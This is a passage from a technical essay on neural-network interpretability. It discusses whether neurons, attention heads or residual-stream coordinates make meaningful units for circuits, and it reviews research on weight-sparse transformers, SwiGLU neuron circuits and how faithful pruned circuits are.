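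About half of Zhang's nodes are coordinates that the MLPs and heads read from or write to the residual stream. These coordinates have no privileged basis in the architecture, so the node count depends partly on arbitrary axes. But counting only attention heads and MLP neurons did not make the pruned circuits smaller either.

Training for modularity has a similar limit. Golechha and colleagues trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 with a loss that rewards separate clusters, then switched the clusters on and off. One cluster could recognize trucks on its own, and accuracy on trucks collapsed when it was off. But clusters in the ordinary network also specialized in classes, so selective damage means little without that comparison. The clustered CNN did have smaller circuits. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry problems, they found hardly any specialization with or without the modularity loss.

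The ablation test can also miss a group of neurons that contributes to a prediction, because other neurons may support the same prediction. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, the circuits alone reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly on average, and removing a circuit typically left about 12% of the predicted token's probability. For some prompts, however, the circuit reproduced the prediction but removing it left much of the probability, because other neurons supported the same token.

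### Which units qualify

The following table applies the two architectural conditions to the parts of a network.

| Units | Does a nonlinearity fix the axes? | Is the scale fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | Yes | No, so one must normalize or use a method that ignores scale |
| GELU neurons | Yes | Yes |
| SwiGLU channels | Yes | For the gate vector only |
| Whole attention heads | Yes, through each head's softmax | Yes, for the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V |
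| Coordinates inside a head | No; with RoPE, queries and keys keep separate planes | No |
| Residual-stream coordinates | No | Only relative to each other |

**ReLU MLPs.** ReLU neurons have the strongest case for being privileged axes, and AlexNet passed a form of rotation test. But that test concerned features. The evidence for dividing a network by neurons is weaker, because when Hod and colleagues lesioned clusters of neurons, the effect was often smaller than when they lesioned random groups.

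In a GELU MLP, scaling a neuron's incoming weights changes the network's function in a way that scaling its outgoing weights cannot undo, so the sizes of the incoming weights are meaningful without normalization. In a transformer, the graph must still use virtual weights, because neurons connect through the residual stream, whose coordinates are not privileged.

The strongest evidence for dividing a current architecture by neurons concerns SwiGLU MLPs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has SwiGLU layers. The model had to follow phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that agrees with the first noun.

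They scored each unit by multiplying the change in its activation between the singular and plural versions of a sentence by the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the highest-scoring units and set the rest to their average activation. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb when only the circuit is kept, and complete if removing only the circuit destroys that preference. With their best scoring method, a circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) was almost perfectly faithful and complete.

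This method meets the condition on scale. Multiplying a channel's ungated vector by c multiplies its activation by c and divides the gradient by c, so the score does not change.

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the MLP outputs, the vectors that each MLP adds to the residual stream. These circuits had to be about 100 times larger than those built from the hidden activations. They attribute the difference to the hidden activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. They also point out that earlier comparisons used MLP outputs as the "neuron" baseline, which made neurons look worse than they are.

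The privileged basis may be only part of the explanation. The hidden layer also has 3.5 times as many units as the stream has coordinates, which leaves more room for features to have their own neurons. Repeating the search after randomly rotating the hidden activations would separate the two explanations, because rotation removes the privileged basis but keeps the number of units.

Whole attention heads are better units than the coordinates inside a head. The axes of those coordinates are largely arbitrary, whereas each head computes its own attention pattern, and mixing two heads generally changes the function.

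In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) change the architecture so that some internal directions matter. They add a random, untrained vector b to a head's queries, which multiplies the unnormalized weight on a token with key k by e^(k·b). The model can then learn to amplify a class of tokens by pointing their keys along the average b. A single vector marks only one direction, not a full set of axes, so rotations that leave it fixed are still symmetries.

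Whole heads must still pass the experimental tests. In the weight decomposition described earlier, most parts of the query and key matrices were spread over every head in a layer, so a head can satisfy the architecture's conditions without being a unit of computation.

Adam favours the coordinate axes of the residual stream, but this is weaker evidence for dividing the stream by coordinates than a nonlinearity would be. A nonlinearity acts on its axes every time the network runs, while Adam acts only during training. The known effect is also mostly confined to a few extreme coordinates, so it is little evidence about the rest. For most trained transformers, there is therefore no good justification for partitioning the stream's coordinates, and the graph should leave them out.

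### Penalties that make the axes matter

Training can change this by penalizing individual weights. In the earlier example of two chains through a two-coordinate stream, rotating the stream by an angle θ has the following effects on its writing and reading weights:

| | θ = 0° | θ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights (L1) | 4 | 5.66 |
| Number of nonzero weights (L0) | 4 | 8 |

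Rotating the signals away from the axes leaves an L2 penalty unchanged, raises an L1 penalty smoothly, and doubles an L0 penalty at the slightest rotation. Penalizing the sum of absolute weights (L1) or the number of nonzero weights (L0) therefore favors connections that line up with the coordinates, even where the architecture permits any rotation. The L0 count also has the advantage that rescaling a neuron doesn't change it.

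OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this on language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code with a limit on the number of nonzero weights, which they tightened gradually over the first half of training. After each optimizer step, they kept only the entries of each weight matrix that were largest in magnitude and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

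Several other choices make individual coordinates meaningful. An extra step keeps the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and at the neurons, queries, keys and values. A rotation would change which activations are largest, so these axes are special even after training. Gao and colleagues also chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which would make a zero coordinate nonzero. They could therefore use neurons, attention channels and stream coordinates as the nodes of a circuit, and nonzero weights as its edges.

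### What sparse training showed

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well with every other node frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact network made the network much worse at the task.

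Part of this gap may come from the units chosen as nodes rather than from the computation. The coordinates of a dense transformer's residual stream are largely arbitrary axes, so a circuit that uses them as nodes has to be large even if the network's computation is simple, as with the MLP outputs in Llama.

Gao and colleagues then worked out three circuits by hand. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type to the end of the string.

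Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If this explanation is right, the average should shrink in a very long list and the model should miscount the depth. The full, unpruned sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the search for small circuits did not select for correct predictions about the full model.

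These results support using neurons as nodes, but they do not give a partition of the network. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only 9 of them, and the other 32 presumably serve other computations. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in more complex tasks are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things. They also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, so building large models this way is impractical.

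Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They set an MLP weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of the text. By their strictest test, which uses ten new samples of text, these shares of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed:

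| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which differ in whether training limited the number of weights. Sparse training made individual weights about six times more likely to have a simple description, though most still had none. The low figures for the dense models do not show that their neurons are uninterpretable, because each MLP weight also depends on the residual stream's arbitrary axes and would have little meaning even if every neuron had one clear function.

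The circuits themselves have drawn criticism. In the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. The researcher then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, and found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

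Some nodes also changed meaning when the rest of the network was removed. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time on a kind of sentence absent from the pruning data, while many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

The researcher replaced deleted nodes with zeros, where Gao and colleagues used averages, and suggests that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The researcher attributes the problem to the search rather than to sparse training. Keeping one small group and deleting everything else gives a search many ways to build a computation that the network never performed. This is a reason to prefer testing a partition into modules by removing one group at a time, which leaves most of the network as it was trained.

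### The case for neurons, and the reply

Neurons have practical advantages over units that a researcher has to learn. The model fixes them, so two people who study the same model study the same units. Finding them takes no extra work. A neuron also keeps its identity from one prompt to the next, so researchers can reuse descriptions of what it does.

Arora and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders, the usual alternative, reconstruct activations imperfectly, so circuits built from them contain error terms that nobody can interpret. Their neuron circuits matched circuits from sparse autoencoders in size and accuracy. They argue that new methods should have to outperform neurons to justify the extra training. They also suggest that gated MLPs may favour sparse neurons, but have not tested this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026)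 cites related evidence, including small sets of neurons that do arithmetic by detecting ranges of numbers.

Arora and colleagues also tried grouping neurons by function. They traced 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

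Convenience does not justify dividing a network by neurons. In this example, people chose the 23 neurons and their groups by reading descriptions, and the other 234 neurons belong to no group. Arora and colleagues list the lack of a principled way to cluster neurons as a limitation of their work. Neurons also cannot be compared across separately trained networks, because they do not match from one network to another.

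The main objection is that a circuit of 200 neurons can be small and accurate for one task and still share many of its neurons with other tasks, as happens in the two-neuron network. Arora and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because finding a small circuit for each task does not show how much the circuits overlap. Zhang measured the overlap in the dense vision transformer and found that 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. A partition has to put each of these nodes in a single group, even though nearly every class depends on them.
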